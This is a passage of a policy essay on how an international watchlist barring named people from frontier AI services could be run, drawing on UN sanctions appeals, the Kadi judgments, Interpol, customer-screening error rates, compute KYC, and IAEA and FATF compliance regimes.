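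A success rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the list is wrong. People with hopeless cases probably don't apply, and some who did support Al-Qaida have since broken with it, which is a good enough reason for removal. Malanjum asks only whether there is a sufficient basis for the listing today, not whether the original decision was right, so a petitioner who never had any link to the group gets the same result as one who left it. The committee also does its own yearly review, which covers, among others, any name it has not looked at for three years. If it reaches no decision, the name stays. Even so, 71 petitions have succeeded, which suggests that these reviews miss a lot.

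The process is slow. The Ombudsperson sent the case of Yassine Chekkouri to the committee on 23 June 2023. Gathering information took six months and the dialogue with him another four. The committee removed him from the list on 23 August 2024, fourteen months after the case began. Another man waited more than thirteen months to hear that he would stay on the list.

Malanjum's complaints show that such an office can be weak even when its recommendations prevail. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven states never answered his requests. The UN's shortage of cash made it hard to plan trips to interview petitioners. The office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, and he worried about who would protect its staff when the post was empty, as it was for most of a year in 2017 and 2018. He also suspected that many listed people had never heard of him. Since 2024, petitioners have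 at least received a redacted copy of his report, which gives them most of the reasoning.

In 2012, Ben Emmerson, then the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, found that the regime still fell short of minimum standards of due process. He wanted an independent adjudicator whose decisions the committee would have to accept.

People on the Council's other sanctions lists, such as those for North Korea or Libya, have no Ombudsperson. They can write to a "focal point", an office in the Secretariat that the Council created in 2006 to forward requests to governments. In 2024 the Council expanded the office's role and let it deal with petitioners more directly, but the office still cannot make a recommendation that takes effect unless every committee member objects. If the Council added an AI list without considering appeals, this weaker procedure would probably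 apply by default.

The Council can also vote to remove a name for political reasons, which can be much quicker, but few listed people can count on the support this takes. In November 2025 it voted to remove Ahmed al-Sharaa, whom the committee had listed in 2013 as the leader of Al-Qaida's branch in Syria. By the time of the vote, he was Syria's president and was about to visit the White House.

### The Kadi judgments

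The Ombudsperson exists partly because of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN committee listed him on 17 October 2001 on suspicion of financing Al-Qaida through a charity. Two days later the European Commission added him to a regulation that froze his assets throughout the European Union. Nobody had shown him any evidence, and he denied the accusation.

Kadi sued the EU institutions and initially lost. In 2005, the Court of First Instance ruled that the EU had no discretion, because its member states had to obey the Security Council and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The court would therefore check only for violations of the most fundamental rules of international law.

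On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling. It held that EU courts must review every EU measure for compliance with fundamental rights, even one that only carries out a Security Council resolution. The freeze had violated Kadi's right to defend himself and his right to effective judicial review, because he could not contest accusations he hadn't seen. It had also unjustifiably restricted his right to property. The court could not cancel the UN listing, and it left the European freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct its procedure.

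The Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept him on the EU list. He sued again and won in 2010. While that ruling was under appeal, he also applied to the Ombudsperson, and the UN committee removed him from its own list in October 2012, almost eleven years after listing him.

The European Court of Justice gave its second judgment in Kadi's case on 18 July 2013. By then it was settled that judges could review such a listing, and the dispute was about how closely they should do so. The court held that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authorities must establish this rather than leave the listed person to prove innocence. If the authorities have good grounds for keeping evidence from the person, a court can examine it in confidence. If they refuse to show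 it even to the judges, the judges must decide without it. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, and he had answered them. The EU institutions had produced nothing to rebut him.

The 2013 judgment would cause more trouble for an AI list than the 2008 one. A summary of reasons is easy to write, but a European regulation that made companies refuse a listed customer would be open to challenge unless someone could produce the underlying evidence in court in Luxembourg. Much of that evidence would be in an American company's logs or an intelligence agency's files. European governments might then have to choose between enforcing the list and obeying their own courts. The Al-Qaida list faced the same risk after 2008, which probably did more than criticism from human rights experts to persuade the Council to accept an independent review.

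### Interpol's notices

Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, faces the problem on a larger scale. It publishes more than 10,000 red notices a year, each asking police worldwide to find a person and, where local law allows, hold them for extradition. Each country decides what legal weight to give a notice, so it has less formal force than a UN listing, though it can still lead to an arrest at an airport.

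Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". An AI list would need a similar rule to keep governments from listing dissidents. The rule could not copy Interpol's wording in full if the list were also meant to keep models away from military laboratories.

A country that wants a red notice must have an arrest warrant or a court decision, and the offence must be reasonably serious. Since 2016 a task force at Interpol's headquarters has checked each request before publication. People who think Interpol holds wrong or improper data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, an independent body whose decisions bind Interpol. Under its 2017 statute, the Commission has four months from the date it accepts a request to decide whether a person may see their data, and nine months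 from that date to decide on correction or deletion. The country that supplied the data can restrict what the person sees. The person usually cannot take the matter to court afterwards. In the United States, a federal appeals court confirmed in 2022 that Interpol is immune from lawsuits.

These safeguards have not stopped abuse. Bahrain obtained a red notice for Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had criticised its ruling family and had refugee status in Australia. Interpol's policy forbids notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, but Thai police still arrested him in Bangkok in November 2018. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. In 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on a notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled it a few weeks later, but he remained in prison in Morocco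 until 2025.

In both cases the central body corrected its mistake fairly quickly, but the person stayed locked up because a national authority had already acted. Refusing someone an AI account is far less serious than jailing them, but a correction could fail in the same way, because a company that has copied a name into its own system won't necessarily remove it when the list changes.

Review before publication is also limited when reviewers depend on the accuser's documents. A warrant from a politically controlled court can be hard to tell from any other warrant. Reviewers of an AI list could at least ask the company for the original logs as an independent source.

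### An invented case: the biologist

In an invented example, a biologist at a public laboratory in Nairobi uses an AI model to study how mutations help the dengue virus escape antibodies. A contractor who works for her connects to the laboratory's account through a relay service that hides his location. The AI company's classifier flags the combination of virus research and a hidden location. The company bans the account and reports the biologist by name to the other major AI companies, which all close her accounts within a week. None of the companies asks the contractor about the relay, which he could explain in five minutes.

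| Model | Notice | Evidence she would see | Review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal sharing between companies | None, unless a company chooses to explain | Whatever a company chooses to show her, or what data protection law lets her request | Each company's own appeal process | None in common |
| UN list with an Ombudsperson | After listing, through her government or the Ombudsperson | A published summary, and later a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report | The Ombudsperson recommends and the committee decides | Deadlines for each stage, about 13 or 14 months in recent cases |
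| UN lists with only a focal point | After listing, through her government | A published summary | The committee that listed her | No date by which she must come off without its agreement |
| EU courts after Kadi | Reasons at the time of the decision or as soon as possible afterwards | The evidence against her, apart from what security requires the authorities to withhold | Judges, who can examine the facts | None, and Kadi's first case took almost seven years |
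| Interpol | None required | What the requesting country allows | A check before publication and an independent commission afterwards | Nine months for deletion, once the commission accepts her request |

Under the UN model, the company would first have to convince a government, say the American one, to propose her name. American officials should then ask Kenya about her, and a phone call to her laboratory might end the matter. If they skipped this step, the other fourteen delegations would have two weeks to object, based on a statement of case that described a virus researcher with a hidden location. They would have no obvious reason to do so. She would learn of the listing at the same time as everyone else, when the UN published her name. About a year later, the Ombudsperson would probably recommend her removal, but without finding that the company had been wrong. A scientist looking for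 grants needs that finding almost as much as she needs the account.

She would fare better before judges applying the Kadi standard. Once she produced the contractor's records, the authorities would have to answer them with evidence. But the judges could annul only the European measure. An American company might still refuse her access under American law, or out of caution.

Interpol would reject the request at once, because no court has issued a warrant for her. The warrant requirement would protect her better than any of the other procedures. But it would also exclude most of the people an AI watchlist is meant to cover, since a company often detects an attempt long before a prosecutor could charge anyone with it.

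None of these precedents fits very well, mainly because of time. Kadi still owned his frozen assets after eleven years. A biologist who loses access to frontier models for fourteen months cannot recover the work she would have done with them, and the models will have advanced by a generation or two. It would make more sense to start with a short refusal that expires automatically. Rasser's proposal for restrictions on AI models, with an emergency decision in 72 hours and a written one within 30 days, could also work for people. During those 30 days, an independent reviewer would read the original logs and hear the biologist's explanation, and the authority would have to justify any longer listing. If it failed, every company that had received her name would have to delete it and confirm the deletion.

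Whether to publish the list is a harder choice. The UN publishes its list so that banks and border guards everywhere can use it, and so that outsiders can criticise it. An AI list could go only to the companies that need it, as most red notices go only to police. This would spare the biologist's reputation if the accusation was false, but it would also make it hard for journalists or researchers to notice that a government was listing its critics. A reasonable compromise might be to keep all names confidential for the first 30 days, then publish the names of organisations but, for individuals, only the number of listings, the grounds and the proposing states.

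### Whether to warn the suspect

Governments have a serious reason for not giving notice before a listing, because a person who knows that a freeze is coming can move the money first. In Kadi's case, the European Court of Justice held that the EU did not have to warn him or hear him before the initial freeze, because doing so would have undermined the measure.

A warned AI user could run as many queries as possible before losing access, open accounts under new names, or download an open-weight model and continue in private. A notice that describes what he did would also show him what the classifiers detect, and might reveal that an intelligence agency is reading his messages.

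Notice can come at the moment of refusal, when the person no longer has any access to exploit. The court took the same approach in 2008, when it held that the EU could freeze Kadi's assets without warning but owed him the reasons at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards. A user whose accounts have all stopped working has effectively been notified already, but he doesn't know why. Keeping the reasons secret hurts an innocent person more than a guilty one, who can usually guess them, as the operator behind the chikungunya request could.

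Even after the refusal, giving the biologist too much detail could expose detection methods and secret sources. But she could defend herself if she knew the dates, the account and the general accusation, "virus research through a concealed connection", without knowing the classifier's settings. Where even a summary would expose an informant, a security-cleared lawyer or a judge could examine the evidence for her. This is worse than seeing it herself, because the lawyer may not be able to ask her about the one fact that would clear her.

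The argument for secrecy is strongest when investigators want to keep watching a suspect. A company might leave a suspected weapon-maker's account open, with the dangerous answers blocked, to find out who else is involved. A refusal would end the operation, so the authority has no reason to put the name on a list of people to refuse. It can instead share the name confidentially with a few investigators until they finish. Police generally need a court's permission to tap a telephone in secret and have to apply again when it expires. The same rule could apply to monitoring an AI user in secret.

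## How AI and cloud companies would check customers against the list

After an authority lists someone, every AI and cloud company has to check whether that person is a customer. Banks have done this kind of screening for decades, and OpenAI already compares new sign-ups with sanctions lists. The main difficulty is telling a listed person from innocent people with similar names. This problem is far worse for a chatbot with a billion users than for a specialised service with a few thousand.

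### From sign-up to refusal

The check starts with proof of identity, because anyone can type a false name into a form. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a common method, in which the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for this only in some cases, such as before a user can use certain capabilities. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare a business customer's details with official company or tax records, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

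Software then compares the customer's name, date of birth and other details with the list. An Arabic or Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and some entries lack a date of birth. If the company accepts only exact matches, it will miss listed people whose names it spells differently from the list, but if it accepts loose matches, it will flag many namesakes. Persona, the identity-checking company that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, lets its clients choose how closely names and birth dates must agree. Persona says that adjusting these settings for OpenAI cut the number of matches by more than 40%. It doesn't say how many listed people the new settings might have missed.

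Next, an employee reviews each alert. If the customer has already shown a passport, the reviewer can compare its number, photograph and date of birth with the listing, and can probably settle most cases in minutes. Otherwise the reviewer has to guess or ask the customer for a document.

If the match is correct, the company can refuse the customer altogether or withhold only its riskier services. OpenAI already limits access without refusing customers altogether in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security researchers. Members who don't meet the programme's account-security rules return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

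The company also has to repeat the check. When the authority adds a name, the company must look for it among existing customers, and when the authority removes one, the company must restore that person's access. A change to an account can also require a new check. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's cyber access if the user turns off a required security setting, and the user must then prove their identity again. After OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected accounts in the programme's lower tier, apologised, and told users to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

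### The lists companies already use

American companies already have to watch for people and organisations on several government lists. The strictest is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN), which includes terrorists, drug traffickers and officials of sanctioned governments. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone on it, or to any business that is at least half owned by listed people.

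The Commerce Department keeps two lists for export controls. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and people who need a licence to receive some or all of the goods and technology that American export rules cover. It already includes AI developers, such as the Chinese companies SenseTime and Zhipu. The Denied Persons List names people and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually for breaking the rules, and may not take part in any transaction involving goods or technology the rules cover.

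The two Commerce lists fit AI services less well than the SDN list because they restrict exports. A laboratory on the Entity List plainly needs a licence to buy an advanced chip. It may not need one to use a model on an American server, because lawyers disagreed in June 2026 about whether remote use counts as an export. An AI company may refuse to serve the laboratory anyway, but it is less clear that the law requires it to.

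Persona can screen against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, and it checks OpenAI's sign-ups in 225 countries and territories. OpenSanctions combines public lists into a database of about 1.8 million entries from 485 sources. Many are politicians and other people in public positions, whom banks examine more closely but don't normally refuse. A company could add an AI watchlist of a thousand names to such a system with little technical difficulty, but it would need to know which names to refuse and which to examine. Reviewing the alerts would take more work than adding the names.

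### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,000 are on the watchlist. A restricted service, perhaps for advanced biology, has 100,000 applicants, of whom 10 are on the list. In both cases, the check detects half of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the size of a service affects the result.

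| | General chatbot | Restricted service |
|---|---|---|
| Users or applicants | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Listed people among them | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 500 | 5 |
| False alerts | About 1.2 million | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 | 4.8%, or 1 in 21 |

If N is the number of users, L the number of listed people among them, d the share of listed people whom the check detects, and f the false match rate among everyone else, then:

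**Share of alerts that are correct = (L × d) ÷ [(L × d) + (N − L) × f]**

For the chatbot, the share of alerts that are correct is 500 ÷ (500 + 1,199,999), or about 0.04%. For the restricted service, it is 5 ÷ (5 + 99.99), or about 4.8%. The restricted service's share is higher because listed people make up one in 10,000 of its applicants, compared with one in 1.2 million of the chatbot's users. If listed people were equally rare in both groups, the smaller service would have fewer false alerts in total, but the same proportion of its alerts would be false.

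If each alert took ten minutes to review, the chatbot company would need about 200,000 hours of work, or around 120 people for a year, while the restricted service would need less than 18 hours. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alerts, the chatbot company would refuse about 12,000 innocent people to stop at most 500 listed ones, and the restricted service would refuse one innocent person.

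Better software would help, but probably not enough. Even if Persona's 40% reduction were entirely in false alerts, the chatbot would still have 720,000 of them. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one user in 2.4 million. The restricted service could wrongly flag one user in 20,000 and still have half of its alerts correct.

The example probably overstates how well the chatbot's check would work, because it assumes both services check equally well. According to Persona, OpenAI thought requiring identity documents from every new user was excessive, so it chose sanctions screening instead. A listed person who signs up under a friend's name will normally pass that screening. A restricted service can require a passport and a selfie, which should catch more listed people and clear more people who only share their names. If it detected nine of the ten listed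 customers and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others, it would have nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the price of a basic identity check at under $2 per user. At that price, checking all of the chatbot's users could cost up to $2.4 billion, compared with $200,000 for the restricted service. Asking only the flagged users for documents would cost up to $2.4 million, but over a million innocent people would have to prove who they were.

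### Checks on people who rent chips

Cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute have a much easier version of this problem, since few customers can afford a frontier training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on customers who used about as much compute as training GPT-4 had required, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time. A purchase this large normally involves a sales team and a contract, so the provider already knows something about the buyer.

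The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and board members. It would identify the people who really controlled the company, including anyone who owned at least a quarter of it, and record their birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would check these details against government registries, the SDN list and the Entity List. The provider could also report a customer to the government for unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern or an unusually large order. To catch customers whose use grew gradually, it would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

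A cloud company would therefore know a good deal about who its customer was, but less about what the customer was doing. It can count chip-hours and see how the chips are connected, which may show whether the customer is training a model or running one. It usually can't inspect the customer's code or data, and some services make this technically impossible. An AI company often knows more about what a customer is doing than about who the customer is. Combining both kinds of information would help investigators more than either kind alone, but it would also be more intrusive.

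When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A presidential order of January 2021 had required the Commerce Department to create such a duty for cloud services generally, to fight malicious hacking. Egan and Heim wanted light checks on ordinary cloud accounts and detailed checks on those above their compute threshold. They also wanted the department to stop companies on the Entity List from renting compute above that threshold without a licence.

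The November 2026 rule applies based on where a company is headquartered, not its name, so a Turkish company would not trigger the remote-access controls just by being on the Entity List. Suppliers will need to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, which is much of a KYC check. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster note an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, which exporters must report.

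In June, two members of Congress proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports could supply information for a watchlist, but a voluntary scheme would miss misuse at providers that chose not to look closely at a valuable customer.

### Checks on scientists

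A restricted service might also work in biology, because fewer people need the most dangerous capabilities. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is harmful, so companies should pay more attention to who is designing it. They propose three tiers of checks for specialised tools that design proteins or genomes.

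In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or other institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and vouches for the project. The company or laboratory that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust and applies stricter criteria for more dangerous tools. It refuses anyone on the SDN list, the Entity List or the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent scientist would need a sponsoring institution.

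The second tier screens what the tool produces. Software compares each new sequence with those of known pathogens, and a reviewer checks whether any flagged sequence fits the user's stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who generates something resembling an influenza protein can continue after review. Someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, would face more questions about the same protein.

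The third tier checks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated alerts or use that doesn't fit the declared project. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. Unlike name-matching, these last two tiers could catch a user who appears on no list.

The tiers would have helped the biologist in the earlier invented case, because her laboratory could have vouched for her and explained the contractor's relay. They would help less when the institution is the problem, as with the military institute behind the chikungunya request. The institute could vouch for its own staff, so the host would have to distrust the institute.

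Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share an exclusion list of users and institutions that have lost access for misuse. They say the framework needs no new legislation, but competing hosts that jointly refuse a customer could run into the competition-law problem that American AI companies already face. They leave review deadlines and appeals to each host, which would be a serious weakness if one host's decision could end a scientist's access everywhere. They report no test of the framework, so its error rates are unknown.

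Wybitul argues more broadly for verifying users of general-purpose models, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. The attacker can also invent a reassuring story or split a dangerous request into questions that look harmless. Under Wybitul's system, basic biology would stay open to everyone, instructions for some laboratory techniques would require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

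This argument is strongest for questions that a model would otherwise refuse. If a company asks for verification only in those cases, users who decline are no worse off, and those who accept can get an answer. OpenAI's cyber programme gives this some support. In April 2026 the company planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

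Asking for documents is harder to justify before answering questions that anyone can ask today. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a keyword search of topic labels covering a million Claude conversations, and nobody tested the system on users. It is a share of conversations, so the share of people who would sometimes have to verify could be considerably larger. The data also covered only free and Pro accounts, which may leave out many professional biologists.

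The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, proposed a similar tiered approach for biological tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026). The framework recommends that research funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who control access properly. This could matter a lot for academic developers, who may find it cheaper to publish a model than to run a service and check its users.

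### Ways around the check

A listed person can use a forged passport or someone else's. A selfie check makes a stolen passport less useful, but it doesn't stop a helper who passes the check under their own name and then hands over the account. OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a physical security key, which protects them if someone steals their password, but a willing helper could lend the key. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses it has approved, which should make a stolen access code harder to use elsewhere.

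Customers who buy through resellers are harder to check, because the company may verify the reseller and never learn who the reseller's customers are. In cloud computing, a customer can also split a large project among several providers or shell companies to stay below a threshold. Bank customers similarly split their transactions when American law required reports of those above $10,000, and Congress later made it a crime to avoid the reports this way. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies ask who is subletting their compute and share information about split orders, as far as competition law allows.

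Some companies may also not check customers very carefully, since every refusal loses a customer. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. An AI company would need some reason to expect that a regulator might check its work.

First-time offenders would pass even a perfect identity check, since they can show a real passport and match no entry on the list. Only the model's filters or monitoring of what they do could stop them, so a company shouldn't relax its filters for everyone who passes the list check.

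The most serious limit of customer checks is that a listed person can run an open-weight model without an account. Later restrictions can't recall copies people already have, and a skilled user can remove many of the safeguards. Feldman and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't work for such tools and say developers must not release them openly. It is already too late to prevent this for some tools, such as Evo 2, a genome-design model whose developers published its parameters in 2025.

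Checks on compute would do little to close this gap. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so most such users would stay well below the threshold Egan and Heim proposed. For capabilities that good open-weight models already offer, a watchlist mainly inconveniences people. It could still matter for capabilities that only closed models have, until open-weight models match them.

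Supporters can reply that a check is useful even if some people get past it. Someone evading it must obtain documents, recruit a helper or pay a reseller, and each step can fail or leave evidence. Singh (2025) reported that OpenAI let the same identity document verify one organisation every 90 days, but OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. An operation with thousands of fraudulent accounts would need thousands of people's documents if every account required verification. If someone used a model in an attack, police could start with a real person, perhaps the helper who lent a passport, when they might otherwise have only a disposable email address.

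This reply is persuasive about amateurs and operations that need many accounts, but less so about intelligence agencies, which can create convincing front companies. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this problem for front institutions. Nobody has yet measured how much identity checks reduce AI misuse. Compliance can also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, yet criminals still launder money.

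### Privacy and people without documents

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their politics. Identity checks would attach a legal name to those conversations, which would make a leak or a government demand for records more harmful. Anthropic says that Persona holds users' identity documents and selfies, that it doesn't use them to train models, and that it shares them only with its fraud-prevention partners or in response to valid legal process. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but it means several large companies depend on the security of one contractor.

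Contractors have lost such data before. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a messaging platform, through a customer-support contractor, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. The files described 269 possible checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for news stories linking a person to subjects such as terrorism or espionage.

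Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that the files held only code that already runs on users' devices. The company later said that no personal data had leaked and that no client used all 269 checks, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The incident is therefore poor evidence that Persona loses people's documents, but it does show how easily a client could screen people for more than their presence on a sanctions list. For example, a search for news that mentions a customer in connection with terrorism could flag a reporter who covers it, or a victim.

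Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim suggest it for cloud companies that want to find shared suspects. It might also let an AI company check its customers without receiving a confidential watchlist or handing over its customer records. However, it works most simply with exact matches, and names and birth dates often don't match exactly.

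Some people who have not been accused of anything would fail the check only because they lack the right document. OpenAI refuses expired IDs, scans, photocopies and digital identity cards, and accepts documents only from countries on its own list. It accepts residence permits, so a refugee with a current permit may pass, but a refugee with only an expired passport would fail. Its cyber programme is also unavailable in some regions. If an international rule required such checks for ordinary AI services, people with poor access to government offices would lose the most.

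Requiring certificates or institutional sponsors could exclude others. A biologist may work in a country that issues no recognised biosafety certificate, or for a small laboratory that foreign hosts have never heard of. Wybitul suggests that companies work with regional authorities and approve such people manually in the meantime. That would require staff who can make exceptions, but OpenAI tells users that nobody can manually override a verification result.

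## How states would be held to the rules

An AI company has little reason to turn away paying customers unless its government checks that it does, and a government can promise to check and then fail to do so. States have faced the same problem with nuclear material, money laundering, arms exports and weapons of mass destruction. The four arrangements they built differ in how they set rules, how they discover breaches and what happens after a breach. Only one, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), regularly tests whether companies screen customers against a list of names, and most countries do badly on the test.

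### Nuclear inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If material is missing or a state refuses access, the agency's director general informs its 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in breach and refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

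All of this depends on a complete declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had visited for years. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and lets it visit undeclared places. States don't have to accept one. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements and 144 had additional protocols, according to the IAEA. The European Union (2026) told the Board that the agency needs these protocols to give credible assurance that a state is hiding nothing.

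Even when a country has a protocol, the IAEA is slow to conclude that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Of the 137 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, the agency reached that conclusion for only 75. For another 61, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material they had declared.

Inspectors have caught Iran hiding nuclear activity. From 2019 they took samples at places Iran had never declared and found traces of uranium at some of them, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) recounted to the IAEA Board in September 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gave the Board the full assessment it had requested of undeclared material and Iran's cooperation. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, about six years after the first samples were taken. Much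 of the activity dated from the early 2000s or before. Inspectors who arrive late may still find uranium particles, which can survive in a building for decades, but an AI company's deleted access logs would leave no comparable trace.

The next day, when inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States later joined in. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Iran had let no inspectors into the bombed sites for almost a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, was unaccounted for. In the previous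 quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). But the Council can't agree on what to do. The U.S. government says earlier Council resolutions against Iran are back in effect (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). China and Russia reject this, and the same dispute left the Council's sanctions committees without chairs for much of 2026.

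The IAEA can tell other governments that a state is refusing inspection, but it can't force that state to admit inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspections. Two of them, the United States and China, have most of the frontier AI developers, so an AI treaty that copied this exemption would exempt most of those developers from full inspections.

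The inspection method would carry over fairly well to compute, which is why several proposals for an AI agency borrow it. A state could declare its large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips. But the count would show little about whether the state was enforcing a watchlist, because a listed person could still be using a model that runs in a data centre where every chip is accounted for.

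### Peer review of banking rules

The FATF is not based on a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to protect the financial system from drug money, and it later took on terrorism and the financing of weapons programmes, according to de Koker's *Supporting the Combating of Financing of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It writes standards that governments put into their own laws. Those laws require banks to identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze the assets of people on certain UN lists. The FATF has 38 members, including the United States and China, and regional bodies extend the same standards to another 156.

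Officials and experts from other countries evaluate each country in turn. They rate its laws and, separately, its results, such as whether banks report suspicious payments and whether courts convict anyone. Under the procedures FATF set out in April 2022 for the current round, evaluations follow a six-year cycle. A country receives a short list of key actions and has three years to complete them. If it fails to complete most of them, FATF automatically sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. FATF (2025) announced that Belgium and Malaysia were the first members to go through the new process.

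Countries with serious failings go on one of two public lists. Those on the FATF's *grey list* (2026) have promised to fix specific problems by agreed dates. Algeria and Namibia came off it in June 2026 after completing their plans and passing on-site visits, according to FATF (2026). Four more countries followed in October. The shorter black list includes Iran and North Korea, against which the FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it asks them to apply stricter checks to dealings, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). De Koker explains that listing hurts a country's economy because banks elsewhere have to treat its customers as riskier, so governments generally work hard to get off the lists.

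Since 2012 the standards have also covered people and organisations that the Security Council names in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must freeze their assets "without delay". A bank can do much of this by comparing its customers' names with the UN list, which de Koker considers relatively easy. Companies would have to do something very similar under an AI watchlist, so the results are probably the best evidence there is on how states would apply one.

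FATF's ratings are discouraging. Its 2022 report rated 52% of its own members and 82% of the regional bodies' members low or moderate at this task. Of 59 countries it examined more closely, only 34% applied the UN's listings without delay. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) reports that, as of April 2025, 55% of FATF members and 90% of the others were rated low or moderate. Only 26 of 194 had laws that fully met the requirement. The 2022 report drew on evaluations of 120 countries, so the higher percentages may come from the countries added since rather than from any country getting worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

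The 2022 report also shows why evaluators need to look beyond the law. About 97% of FATF members had largely or fully adequate laws on customer checks, yet 97% of the 120 countries evaluated had low or moderate ratings for how well businesses carried out such measures. Banks did much better than other businesses. In a smaller sample, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72% of countries, while estate agents did so in only 10%. Banks have had decades of practice and have faced some very large fines. An AI start-up that has never screened anyone would probably perform more like an estate agent than a bank at first.

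Much of the FATF's method could carry over to AI. Evaluators could check how each government supervises its AI companies without inspecting the companies themselves, as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. But an AI version would need some other body to supply the list, since the FATF doesn't choose whom to name under this standard. A six-year cycle is also too slow, because a company could appear, release several generations of models and close between two evaluations.

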